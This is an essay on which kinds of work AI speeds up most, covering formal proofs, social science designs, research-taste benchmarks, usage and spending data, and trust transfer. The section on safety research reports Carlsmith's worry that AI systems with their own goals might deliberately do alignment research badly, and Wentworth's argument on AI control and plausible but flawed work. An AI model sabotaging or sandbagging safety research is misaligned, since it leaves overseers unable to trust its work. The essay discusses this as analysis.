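A February post on Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, compared AI in mathematics to an early-career graduate student who is good at searching the literature and writing drafts. The Fields medalist Martin Hairer thought mathematics was fairly safe because he hadn't seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea. By late November, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out.

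DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked with Claude for about six weeks to prove a more general conjecture that implies the Riemann hypothesis. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis together in about 2050. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleeping. Mathematicians don't yet understand how it works.

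They can trust it anyway because Lean separates the claim from the argument. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, defines the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines as the claim that every zero of a certain function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. People have to read those lines and the definitions behind them to make sure they match what mathematicians mean. A small program then checks that each step of the argument follows from earlier ones, whether a person or a model wrote it. Anyone with the files can repeat the check, and members of the Lean community did so independently.

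An ordinary written proof has no such protection. On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them with formal versions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and other work that relied on it. It also revised fourteen others. Three in 700 is a low rate, but readers could not have known in advance which three would be withdrawn. Lean would have caught this kind of error in a formal proof.

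### Counterexamples and proofs

AI may still be better at some kinds of mathematics than at others. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) considered this in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, a few days after OpenAI announced ten major results. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, which solved one of the most important open problems in group theory. Gowers found the results extraordinary but doubted that models were better than all humans at all of mathematics. Models work so fast that he would have expected many more results if they were.

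He also noticed that counterexamples had settled nearly all of the most famous problems they had solved. A counterexample can be very easy to check. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so someone might conjecture that it always does. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the conjecture is false. A proof that a formula always works would have to cover infinitely many cases. One possible explanation for the pattern is that models can guess and check, as AlphaEvolve does with hexagons.

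Gowers points out that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some number N is a sum of three primes. Strictly speaking, he refuted the claim that no such N exists by finding one. But nobody calls N a counterexample, because the hard part was proving the result for the odd numbers above it.

Some counterexamples are hard to check too. A sofic group is one that permutations of finite sets can approximate as closely as you like. To show that a group isn't sofic, a mathematician has to rule out every such approximation, which no program can do by trying them one at a time. So guessing and checking can't fully explain this result.

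Gowers expected his post to become outdated quickly, and it did. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true, so settling it took a proof rather than a counterexample. OpenAI's October release also resembles the flood of results he had found missing in August. Models may have had an advantage with counterexamples, but they soon moved beyond them. People had posed these problems, though, in some cases more than a century ago, so the results don't answer Ord's question of whether AI can decide which statements are worth proving, or invent a new field.

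### What young mathematicians expect

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and related fields, almost all of whom answered before OpenAI's October release. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected an academic post to be harder to get. According to DeepTech, more than half of those who used AI in their research didn't enjoy it. Yet of the 181 who explained how they got a subscription, 62% paid for it themselves.

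The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It describes itself as an informal temperature check. It measures what young mathematicians fear, and the job market could turn out differently.

One respondent found it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI and that they would fund fewer. Another imagined an administrator choosing between buying a professor $2,000 worth of tokens and hiring a postdoc for $40,000 a year. Both could be right if the remaining professors become more valuable but postdocs don't.

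In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect mathematicians to spend less effort competing to prove theorems first and more on understanding, judgment and explanation. They want departments to give more weight to talks, discussions and oral examinations when hiring, because a paper no longer shows what its author can do. This fits the economists' argument that judgment gains value as checkable work gets cheaper, but young people still have to acquire that judgment somehow. One respondent got a first paper, and a mentor, because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do those calculations, and Catalini and colleagues worry about losing this kind of early training.

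### Better designs than questions

In social science, AI has also taken over much of the work that follows from a well-defined question. In January 2026, the political scientist Andy Hall tested whether AI could gather data, run the analysis and write a paper. By November, the task seemed almost trivial to him. So in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested whether AI could also choose the question.

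They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after seeing summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field and Hall's former advisor. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models, and others were doctoral students who specialized in American politics but didn't know Snyder's work well. The graders judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

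GPT-4 beat Snyder on design only 9% of the time. Early models tended to propose comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, even though such states usually differ in many other ways. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule creates comparable groups. For example, a researcher can compare districts where a candidate barely won with those where the candidate barely lost. Almost all the leading models released since January beat Snyder's published designs, but most still lost to him on the choice of question.

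This is close to the same-field comparison that the evidence on forecasting and medicine lacked. The same model wrote both parts of each proposal, so it is hard to explain why one part was better by pointing to the money spent on the model or the amount of political science in its training data. A design is also easier to assess, because political scientists mostly agree on what makes a comparison unreliable.

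The result on questions is harder to interpret, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether "quality" means anything here, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. However, graders can share a general preference without agreeing on particular cases. Suppose each grader has a 65% chance of preferring Snyder's question, whatever the two questions are. Snyder then wins about two thirds of the comparisons, but two graders agree 54.5% of the time, which is what you'd expect by chance from people with that leaning. AI could learn the general preference from such grades, but not which of two similar questions is better.

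The comparison was also hard for the models, because it set them against highly cited work from a long career. But the models may have had an advantage on designs, because a proposal can name a promising natural experiment without anyone checking whether the records exist, while Snyder had to carry out the studies he published.

### Damaged inscriptions and old datasets

Some work in the humanities is checkable too. In 2025 Yannis Assael, Thea Sommerschield and colleagues published Aeneas, a Google DeepMind model that fills gaps in damaged Latin inscriptions. They could create plenty of test questions by hiding letters in surviving text and checking whether the model recovered them. For gaps of up to ten letters, the right restoration was among the model's top 20 suggestions 73% of the time. The model also dated inscriptions, and its dates differed from historians' estimates by about 13 years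 on average.

Given the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, Aeneas produced two likely dates, either around the last decade BC or between AD 10 and 20. Historians had already argued for both. The model found the same evidence they had but couldn't settle the argument. Training it to restore hidden letters also doesn't help it judge how far to believe Augustus.

Replication also has a part that can be checked and a part that requires judgment. If a study reports that a reform raised turnout by 2 percentage points, an agent can run the original code on the original data and check whether it produces the same number. Whether the study compared the right towns is a matter of judgment, although an agent can test whether the result changes with different towns. In early 2025, Abel Brodeur and colleagues reported an experiment in which teams that relied mainly on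 ChatGPT did much worse at reproducing published results than teams without it. Hall's test a year later shows that this finding quickly became outdated.

AI can now produce entire papers in bulk. Hall and Myers point to a project in which agents have written about 1,000 papers evaluating public policies. Counting the papers and rerunning their code is easy, but finding out how many taught anyone something new would take a lot of expert reading.

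### Money, data and agreement

These fields differ in more than how easily people can check results, but adoption doesn't seem to be the main difference. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists from early 2026, in which more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research. In the autumn survey of mathematicians, about 85% named at least one task for which they used AI. The surveys were half a year apart and used different questions, but they give no sign that social scientists refuse to use AI. Only 20% of the social scientists had adopted coding agents. This may matter more, because an agent can carry out an analysis, while a chatbot mostly describes how to do one.

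Money is a more likely explanation. Brandenberger and colleagues note that AI companies have made mathematics a new standard for measuring their models. Anthropic employs a number theorist, and a company that proves a famous conjecture makes headlines around the world, which a study of school boards would not do. But companies like mathematics partly because nobody can dispute a checked proof, so checkability explains some of the money too.

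Fields also differ in how much new data they need, which has little to do with how easily their results can be checked. A mathematical proof needs no new facts about the world. A study of how a 2026 law affects children's exam results in 2030 has to wait until 2030, and a history of a village may depend on parish records that nobody has scanned. Better reasoning can't supply this data, so AI would probably speed up such work less than mathematics even if everyone agreed on what made a study good.

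Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes, and there is no common unit for comparing a theorem with a history book. Comparisons within a field are more useful, and AI research now has several.

### Where agents succeed at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its agents complete the research tasks that its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures, all for success without human help:

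| Task | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% |

The first two rows compare March with October. Some of the improvement between those months may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents, rather than from the agents getting better.

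Checkability doesn't explain the last two rows well, since verifier's law would predict the opposite result. A program can test whether serving code gives the right output and how fast it runs. Watching a training run means noticing that something looks wrong, which seems to take more judgment.

Difficulty probably explains some of the difference. Serving code has to run fast on many machines, and a small mistake can ruin it. Training runs may also be healthy most of the time. If 79 out of 100 checks should find nothing wrong, an agent that always reports no problems will be right 79% of the time.

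Failures in monitoring may also be easier to miss. People soon notice broken serving code, while a problem that an agent overlooked in a training run might never come to light. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier that counted successes only on tasks for which it could find a true outcome. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, but any such measure has trouble with work whose result nobody can establish. Suppose 60% of tasks have clear outcomes, and agents succeed at 46% of those but only 10% of the others. Their real success rate is then about 32%.

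In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI staff still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of AI in coming up with ideas.

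The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and that AI assistance likely explains most of the speedup. METR had no comparison group, and the estimate doesn't cover research with vaguer goals.

### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of research taste. In each of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a model, the model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, always the same one, writes the code, runs it and reports the result, so that coding skill isn't mistaken for taste. The first model then chooses another experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on one chip. Anthropic's test of next steps relied on a judge to guess where a suggestion would have led, whereas in *TasteVal* the second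 AI runs every experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same assistant, and compared the model with the best human attempt at each task. If the expert who made that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

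Models' final scores have improved more slowly. Measured against the expert's score, with no credit for speed, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023 and haven't accelerated. The speed at which models reach an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to go beyond it. Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

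Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a published part. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for real invention to help, so these results are only weak evidence that models are less original than people.

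The tasks are deliberately easy to verify, usually with a score within ten minutes. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the way it was calculated on four of them:

| Model | Multiplier with score visible | Multiplier with score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Improvement | 8 times | 9.5 times |

Each model lost half or more of its efficiency, although with only four tasks this could be chance. The experts never tried the hidden-score versions, so the right-hand column compares models without a score to people who had one. The bottom row matters more for the dispute between one curve and two, because it shows that efficiency grew about as fast from the older model to the newer one without a visible score as with one.

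That supports the view that skill spreads, at least to research where a score exists but is hidden from the model. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the hidden score. This would be harder if nobody knew what a good result would look like.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what people published in the same four research areas in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this test rewards a model for predicting what researchers will do, so a model would lose marks for proposing something better that nobody tried.

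### Whether safety research falls behind

If AI speeds up measurable research most, it could make models more powerful faster than it helps people make them safe. Capability research, the work of making models better at tasks, often has a benchmark score to raise. Some safety research does too, but a lot of it is about whether people could trust a system that doesn't exist yet.

Agents can do very well at the measurable part of research. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers and agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's unreliable answers. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Each method was scored on how much of the lost performance it recovered. If the strong model gets 60% of questions right after learning from weak answers and 80% after learning from correct ones, a method that reaches 75% closes three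 quarters of the gap. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap, and Anthropic's agents closed 97%.

However, people had chosen both the problem and the score, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents showed that they could raise the score, which is useful if it also improves real supervision, but someone still has to find out whether it does. Capability research has the same problem, since a trick that improves a small model may fail on a large one, but there researchers soon see the failure in the larger model's scores.

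Models have shown much less skill at judging which safety research to do. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models see 92 pairs of proposals and predict which one in each pair experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may be barely better than guessing.

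This doesn't show that safety is worse off than other fields. Opus 5.5 succeeded on TasteVal by designing experiments for a fixed problem, while TASTE tests agreement about which research sounds most worthwhile. Models also struggled to choose concrete approaches in IdeaTaste and to choose questions in political science. A fairer conclusion is that AI speeds up research in every field where the results can be scored, and safety benefits less to the extent that less of its research can be scored.

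In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this problem may be manageable in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems want or do what people intend. He separates empirical work, such as running experiments on today's models, from conceptual work, such as deciding whether a safety argument would still hold for a system smarter than its designers. Empirical work is easier to evaluate because it resembles ordinary science. Carlsmith hopes that AI can do a lot of empirical work first, and that some of it will produce better ways to evaluate conceptual work. He also worries that AI systems with their own goals might deliberately do the research badly.

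John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a more pessimistic argument a few months earlier in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He thinks deliberate sabotage is a smaller danger than sloppy work that looks good. If a company asks an early AI system how to align a much more powerful one, the answer may contain a subtle mistake that neither the system nor its users detect. The company then builds the more powerful system with misplaced confidence. Thousands of agents could make this worse by producing so much plausible research that no one can read it all.

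The main question is whether people can get better at judging conceptual work before they have to rely on that judgment. Researchers could test Carlsmith's plan by planting known flaws in safety arguments and measuring whether new AI tools help experts find more of them. This would make part of the judgment a checkable task, but researchers can only plant flaws they already understand. Wentworth is most worried about flaws they don't understand.

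Companies can also put more people on safety, regardless of what AI does well. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's researchers spent 77% more workweeks on safety and alignment over the period from January through September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who changed teams, and the aftermath of a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

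## Whether use and spending follow checkability

AI's strength at checkable work doesn't determine what people do with it. The tasks people use AI for, the tasks firms pay for and the tasks developers train for could all differ. For example, a parent can ask a free chatbot about a custody dispute while a bank pays millions for coding agents and a developer trains its next model to design chips.

### What people ask chatbots

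In 2025 OpenAI and a Harvard economist published a large study of how consumers use ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT Users Want* and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* give these shares:

| Purpose | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% |
| Writing | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Programming | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

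ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that about 10% of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching, a form of practical guidance. OpenAI called coding and self-expression niche uses, but ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day, so even a small share was many messages. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for about 48 million messages a day, and practical guidance for about 700 million.

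These categories don't closely match how checkable the tasks are. Practical guidance, for example, includes questions about how to unblock a sink, where the user soon sees whether the water drains, and whether to report a colleague, where the user may never learn if the advice was right. Much of the writing people want, such as a condolence letter, is hard to check in training but easy to check in use. Verifier's law could therefore be right about what AI is good at but a poor predictor of what people use it for.

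Practical guidance, writing and information still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Making and analyzing images and other media was the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. But such figures leave out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), so they miss work that programmers move from ChatGPT to Codex.

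Anthropic's users are more technical than ChatGPT's. In a sample from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) classified 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer site, as computing and mathematical tasks. It also classified conversations by purpose, with 42% personal and 12% coursework. The computing category is broader than programming, but its share is still much larger than the 4.2% of ChatGPT use that is programming. What a product is used for seems to depend at least as much on who it attracts as on what the technology does best.

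In its June report, Anthropic (2026) looked at what each conversation produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. More than 80% of the conversations that produced guidance were personal. On weekends, users shifted from business letters and slide decks toward emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

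### What businesses do with it

Business use looks very different. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the tokens that Codex and ChatGPT together generated for OpenAI's business customers. Coding and operating computer systems accounted for nearly 75% of messages to agents. Writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT in those companies, and even among software and data engineers, slightly less than half of ChatGPT messages concerned code.

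Coding makes up a larger share of AI use when use is measured in tokens rather than conversations. In Anthropic's data on work conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation took about a fifth as many. A company that asked for 15 explanations and one app would use about half its tokens on the app. Measuring by tokens also gives more weight to heavy users. The top tenth of OpenAI's business customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January.

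Agents are now spreading beyond engineering. Since February, the number of weekly Codex users has grown 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. These multiples don't show how many users each field has. At these rates, a firm that began with 1 lawyer and 1,000 engineers on Codex would now have 108 lawyers and 5,000 engineers. According to The Next Web, non-developers make up roughly 20% of Codex's weekly users.

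OpenAI says software came first because a codebase supplies clear context, tests make the results easier to verify, and better coding speeds up AI research itself. Only the second of these reasons is about checkability. OpenAI says other office work has moved more slowly because it often comes with little context, is hard to specify and lacks clear criteria for success.

### Where the money goes

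Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that companies are spending $177 billion a year on deploying AI. Applications account for $77.3 billion of this, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on the estimates. Coding is the largest application category at $34 billion (44%), followed by chatbots and office assistants at $25 billion (32%). Spending on coding grew 7.7-fold in a year, while spending on assistants tripled. Those growth rates imply that a year earlier, coding made up about 23% of application spending and assistants 44%.

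Menlo, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, drew on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Anthropic has a lot to gain if people believe that AI spending is concentrated in coding. Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the coding market, and *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies hold 70% of it. Even if the estimate for coding is too high by a third, spending on coding would still roughly match spending on assistants.

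Spending is more concentrated in checkable work than consumer use is, partly because buyers have to justify what they spend. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* predicts that AI will struggle to sell where its benefits are hard to quantify. A support manager can show that customers now wait two hours for an answer instead of nine, but a chief executive who used AI to think through a merger has no similar figure to show.

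But spending on AI for coding doesn't always serve the software industry. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves. A hospice that uses a coding agent to build its own visiting schedule adds to the coding total, although its nurses and patients benefit. The spending figures also cover only AI, so they can't be used to test Baumol's argument that judgment will take a growing share of overall spending.

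Consumers also pay for AI. Earlier in 2026, Dresser wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that businesses provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue and should catch up with consumers by the end of the year. At that point, most of the revenue still came from consumers, who mainly use AI for guidance, writing and information. But we can't tell from a subscription which of these uses someone is paying for.

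Anthropic gets most of its revenue from large customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analysis of the company's finances, attributes $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, to about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over a year, and the rest to about 40 million smaller customers. That is roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one, so losing one large customer costs as much as losing more than 9,000 small ones. This can affect which complaints Anthropic fixes first, even if it doesn't care more about code than about divorce.

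### What developers train for

Outsiders have to guess at training priorities. Benchmarks offer a clue, since developers want to do well on the ones that customers watch.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark for what they consider the most valuable uses of AI. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models earn a high return, rather than from the economy as a whole. They chose 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, law, finance, biology and AI research, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%, and nearly every model scores zero on the finance and legal tasks.

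This is a forecast by Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip and AI industries. They built GDPx with 14 specialized data companies, which may profit if developers train for the domains it covers.

The choice of domains follows expected returns more than checkability. The domains include law, where lawyers often disagree about what makes a good argument, but not insurance, where insurers keep detailed records of claims and eventually learn what each one cost. Checkability probably has more influence on the choice of tasks within each domain. A benchmark needs tasks that someone can score, so it is more likely to test finding conflicting clauses in a contract than advising a family firm on whether to sue its biggest customer.

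There are signs that developers aim more widely than GDPx does. Kan and colleagues complain that GDPval, with its 44 occupations, is still the most popular general benchmark in announcements of new models. OpenAI says that targeted efforts to improve on tests like GDPval are bringing more office work within reach. But OpenAI also says that coding speeds up AI research, so a company that wants AI to help build its successors has a reason to train for code even if no customer asks for it.

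### Too little advice, or bad advice

The usage figures make it doubtful that people get too little personal advice from AI. People send hundreds of millions of messages a day seeking practical guidance, and they ask Claude medical and emotional questions on weekends even though no one has sold them a special product for this.

Many people may still go without help even when total use is high. If a town's residents ask a chatbot about their rent 10,000 times a month, those messages could come from every tenant with a problem or from a few hundred who ask constantly. To find out which, researchers would have to start with people who have a problem and see how many got help.

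AI may also underserve some work inside organizations. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other parts of their jobs. When it asked people which tasks AI would never be able to do, the most common answers involved judgment and awareness of context. The figures don't show whether managers are missing useful help or are right not to trust AI with decisions such as whom to promote.

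For advice, the more likely problem is that people use AI heavily but few buyers pay for quality. A company that buys a bad coding agent can see that its code fails tests and switch to a rival. A widow who gets poor advice about selling her house may never know it was poor, and if she uses a free account, she has no payment to withhold. Advertising could fund free advice, and Sacra notes that OpenAI has begun testing ads in ChatGPT's cheaper tiers. But advertisers pay for attention, which is much easier to measure than the quality of advice.

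### Why tutoring is easier to judge

Tutoring is a useful case because it is a common form of guidance and students eventually take a test. Usage figures alone can't show whether tutoring helps students learn.

Anthropic found that Claude produced a document or report in 21% of conversations about coursework and an explanation in 20%. An explanation may teach a student something, but a finished report may replace practice the student needed.

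Students may also get less than the best help available. In its February sample, Anthropic found that people on Claude.ai used Opus, then its most capable model class, for 34% of tasks typical of software developers but only 12% of tasks typical of tutors. A cheaper model may already be good enough for most tutoring, or students may be trying to stay within their usage limits.

A school could find out whether an AI tutor helps by giving it to randomly chosen classes and comparing their test scores with those of the other classes. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and an equal fall would move the student to about the 40th. The number of tutoring messages could be the same in both cases, but the school would know within a term whether the tutor had raised or lowered scores.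 It is much harder to find out whether advice about a marriage or a job helped.

### Other reasons for uneven use

Checkability is only one of several factors that could lead to AI being used more in software. Another is liability. A game studio that ships a bug can usually release a fix the next day, while a hospital that acts on a bad recommendation may end up in court. Regulation and customers' ability to pay could also matter. So could the state of customers' records, because a programmer's work is already text on a computer, but much of what a marriage counselor knows was never written down.

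OpenAI's ranking of eight industries by their use of its products gives mixed support to these explanations. Health care and social assistance came sixth or seventh on all four measures, as one might expect if liability and regulation hold firms back. But finance and insurance are also heavily regulated, and they came second for ChatGPT adoption and third for Codex adoption. Construction came last for Codex, perhaps because much of the work happens away from a screen. Professional and scientific services came first, although that category includes software consultants as well as lawyers.

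These causes are also hard to separate from checkability. Digital records make it easier to build a verifier, liability is a greater worry when a mistake stays hidden for years, and ability to pay depends partly on whether a buyer can prove that the product works. Comparing similar tasks would help separate them. A program can test code for both a video game and an insulin pump, but a mistake in the pump's code can kill someone. If makers of medical devices bought far fewer coding agents than game studios of the same size, liability or regulation would explain the difference better than checkability.

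## Whether people carry trust from mathematics and code over to advice

Many people ask chatbots for advice they can't check. They may trust it partly because they have seen AI do well at something else. For example, a woman whose chatbot has just fixed her spreadsheet may trust its advice about her marriage too much.

The hypothesis is that seeing a system succeed at checkable tasks makes people rely on it more for tasks where they don't know how good it is, and that this increase is larger than the evidence warrants. Some increase can be reasonable. Suppose 50 of 100 AI systems are good at algebra, and someone picks one at random and finds that it is one of those 50.

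| | Good at this, out of all 100 | Good at this, out of the 50 that are good at algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 50 | 45 |
| Marriage advice | 50 | 27 |

The chance that the system is good at physics rises from 50% to 90%, but the chance that it gives good marriage advice rises only to 54%. Someone who raised both to 90% would greatly overestimate the chance that its marriage advice is good.

Training on checkable tasks can weaken the inference further. If developers made all 100 systems good at algebra and left their advice as it was, success at algebra would be no evidence of good advice, because the systems that give bad advice would succeed too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls it a fallacy of composition to infer broad competence from strong performance on a narrow task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be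 very good on average and still hard to use well if people can't see where it is unreliable.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 tasks, from mathematics to law.

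For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change what people expected of the second. According to a later summary in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), people generalized from mathematics to physics but not to literature. That is roughly what they should do in the example with 100 systems, so it counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis.

People still made wrong predictions when tasks seemed related. Llama-2 70B, an open model, correctly answered a question about what David Hume thought morality was based on. People who saw this became more confident that it could identify which of two stories described something clearly wrong, one about a stabbing and the other about a parent who took away a son's games for skipping school. The model answered incorrectly. People had taken its knowledge of what philosophers wrote about ethics, which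 is a checkable skill, as a sign of moral judgment.

Vafa and colleagues also compared people's likely expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched those expectations best when mistakes mattered little. It did worst when users needed to be 99% sure before relying on it, because people had become overconfident about it, although the differences between models were small.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people assume that problems hard for a person are also hard for an AI. ChatGPT solved 82% of the 414 school mathematics problems they gave it, compared with 67% for people, and it did no better on the problems people found easy. They then asked 911 people to predict its performance. Success on a problem that people find hard raised expectations more than success on an easy one, even though difficulty for people did not predict how ChatGPT would do. If people reason this way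 outside the laboratory, an AI's proof of a famous conjecture would impress them far more than it should.

In a follow-up, people solved 78% of an easier set of problems and 23% of a harder set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI only the harder set. After 60 practice decisions with feedback, 34% of participants still gave it both sets when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as an anonymous "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a humanlike manner seems to encourage people to treat an AI's skill as general.

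*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the closest test of whether trust carries over between different kinds of work. Its 240 participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% on these tasks and varied the order of the tasks. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task gave an estimate 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished a task thinking the AI was right 80% of the time would therefore start the next with an estimate about 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished at 30%.

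Some of this link may come from people who are optimistic about every task. But the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task also predicted people's starting estimate for the next one, in an analysis that left out their earlier estimates.

This carryover may not have been excessive. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That is right for their simulation, where they set the accuracy on each task separately, but participants didn't know this. Real systems that are good at one task are often good at others, so carrying over a third of an impression might be sensible.

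All three tasks also had correct answers, which participants saw after every attempt. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether success at mathematics or code raises trust in advice. Researchers could show one randomly chosen group an AI solving hard problems and another group the same AI failing at them, then give both groups identical advice about a real decision. If the first group followed the advice more often, trust would have transferred. To show that it had transferred more than it should, they would also need to know how strongly skill at such problems goes together with skill at advice in real systems, and that requires some way to score advice.

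### Distrust of machines on subjective tasks

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and that making a task seem more objective could increase their trust. If users still thought this way, an AI's record in mathematics would do little to make them accept its advice on love.

Surveys still find the pattern. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 Swiss adults in March 2025 how far AI should be involved in 17 tasks, from 0 (only a human) to 100 (only AI). The same people rated how objective each task was and how risky a mistake would be:

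| Task | AI involvement wanted | Objectivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming software | 62 | 62 | 52 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 33 | 25 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 65 | 72 |
| Selecting a candidate for a job | 26 | 52 | 53 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 63 | 71 |

Among tasks of equal risk, people wanted more AI in the ones they saw as more objective. They rated court judgments and programming as equally objective but wanted far less AI in court judgments, apparently because a mistake there would be so serious.

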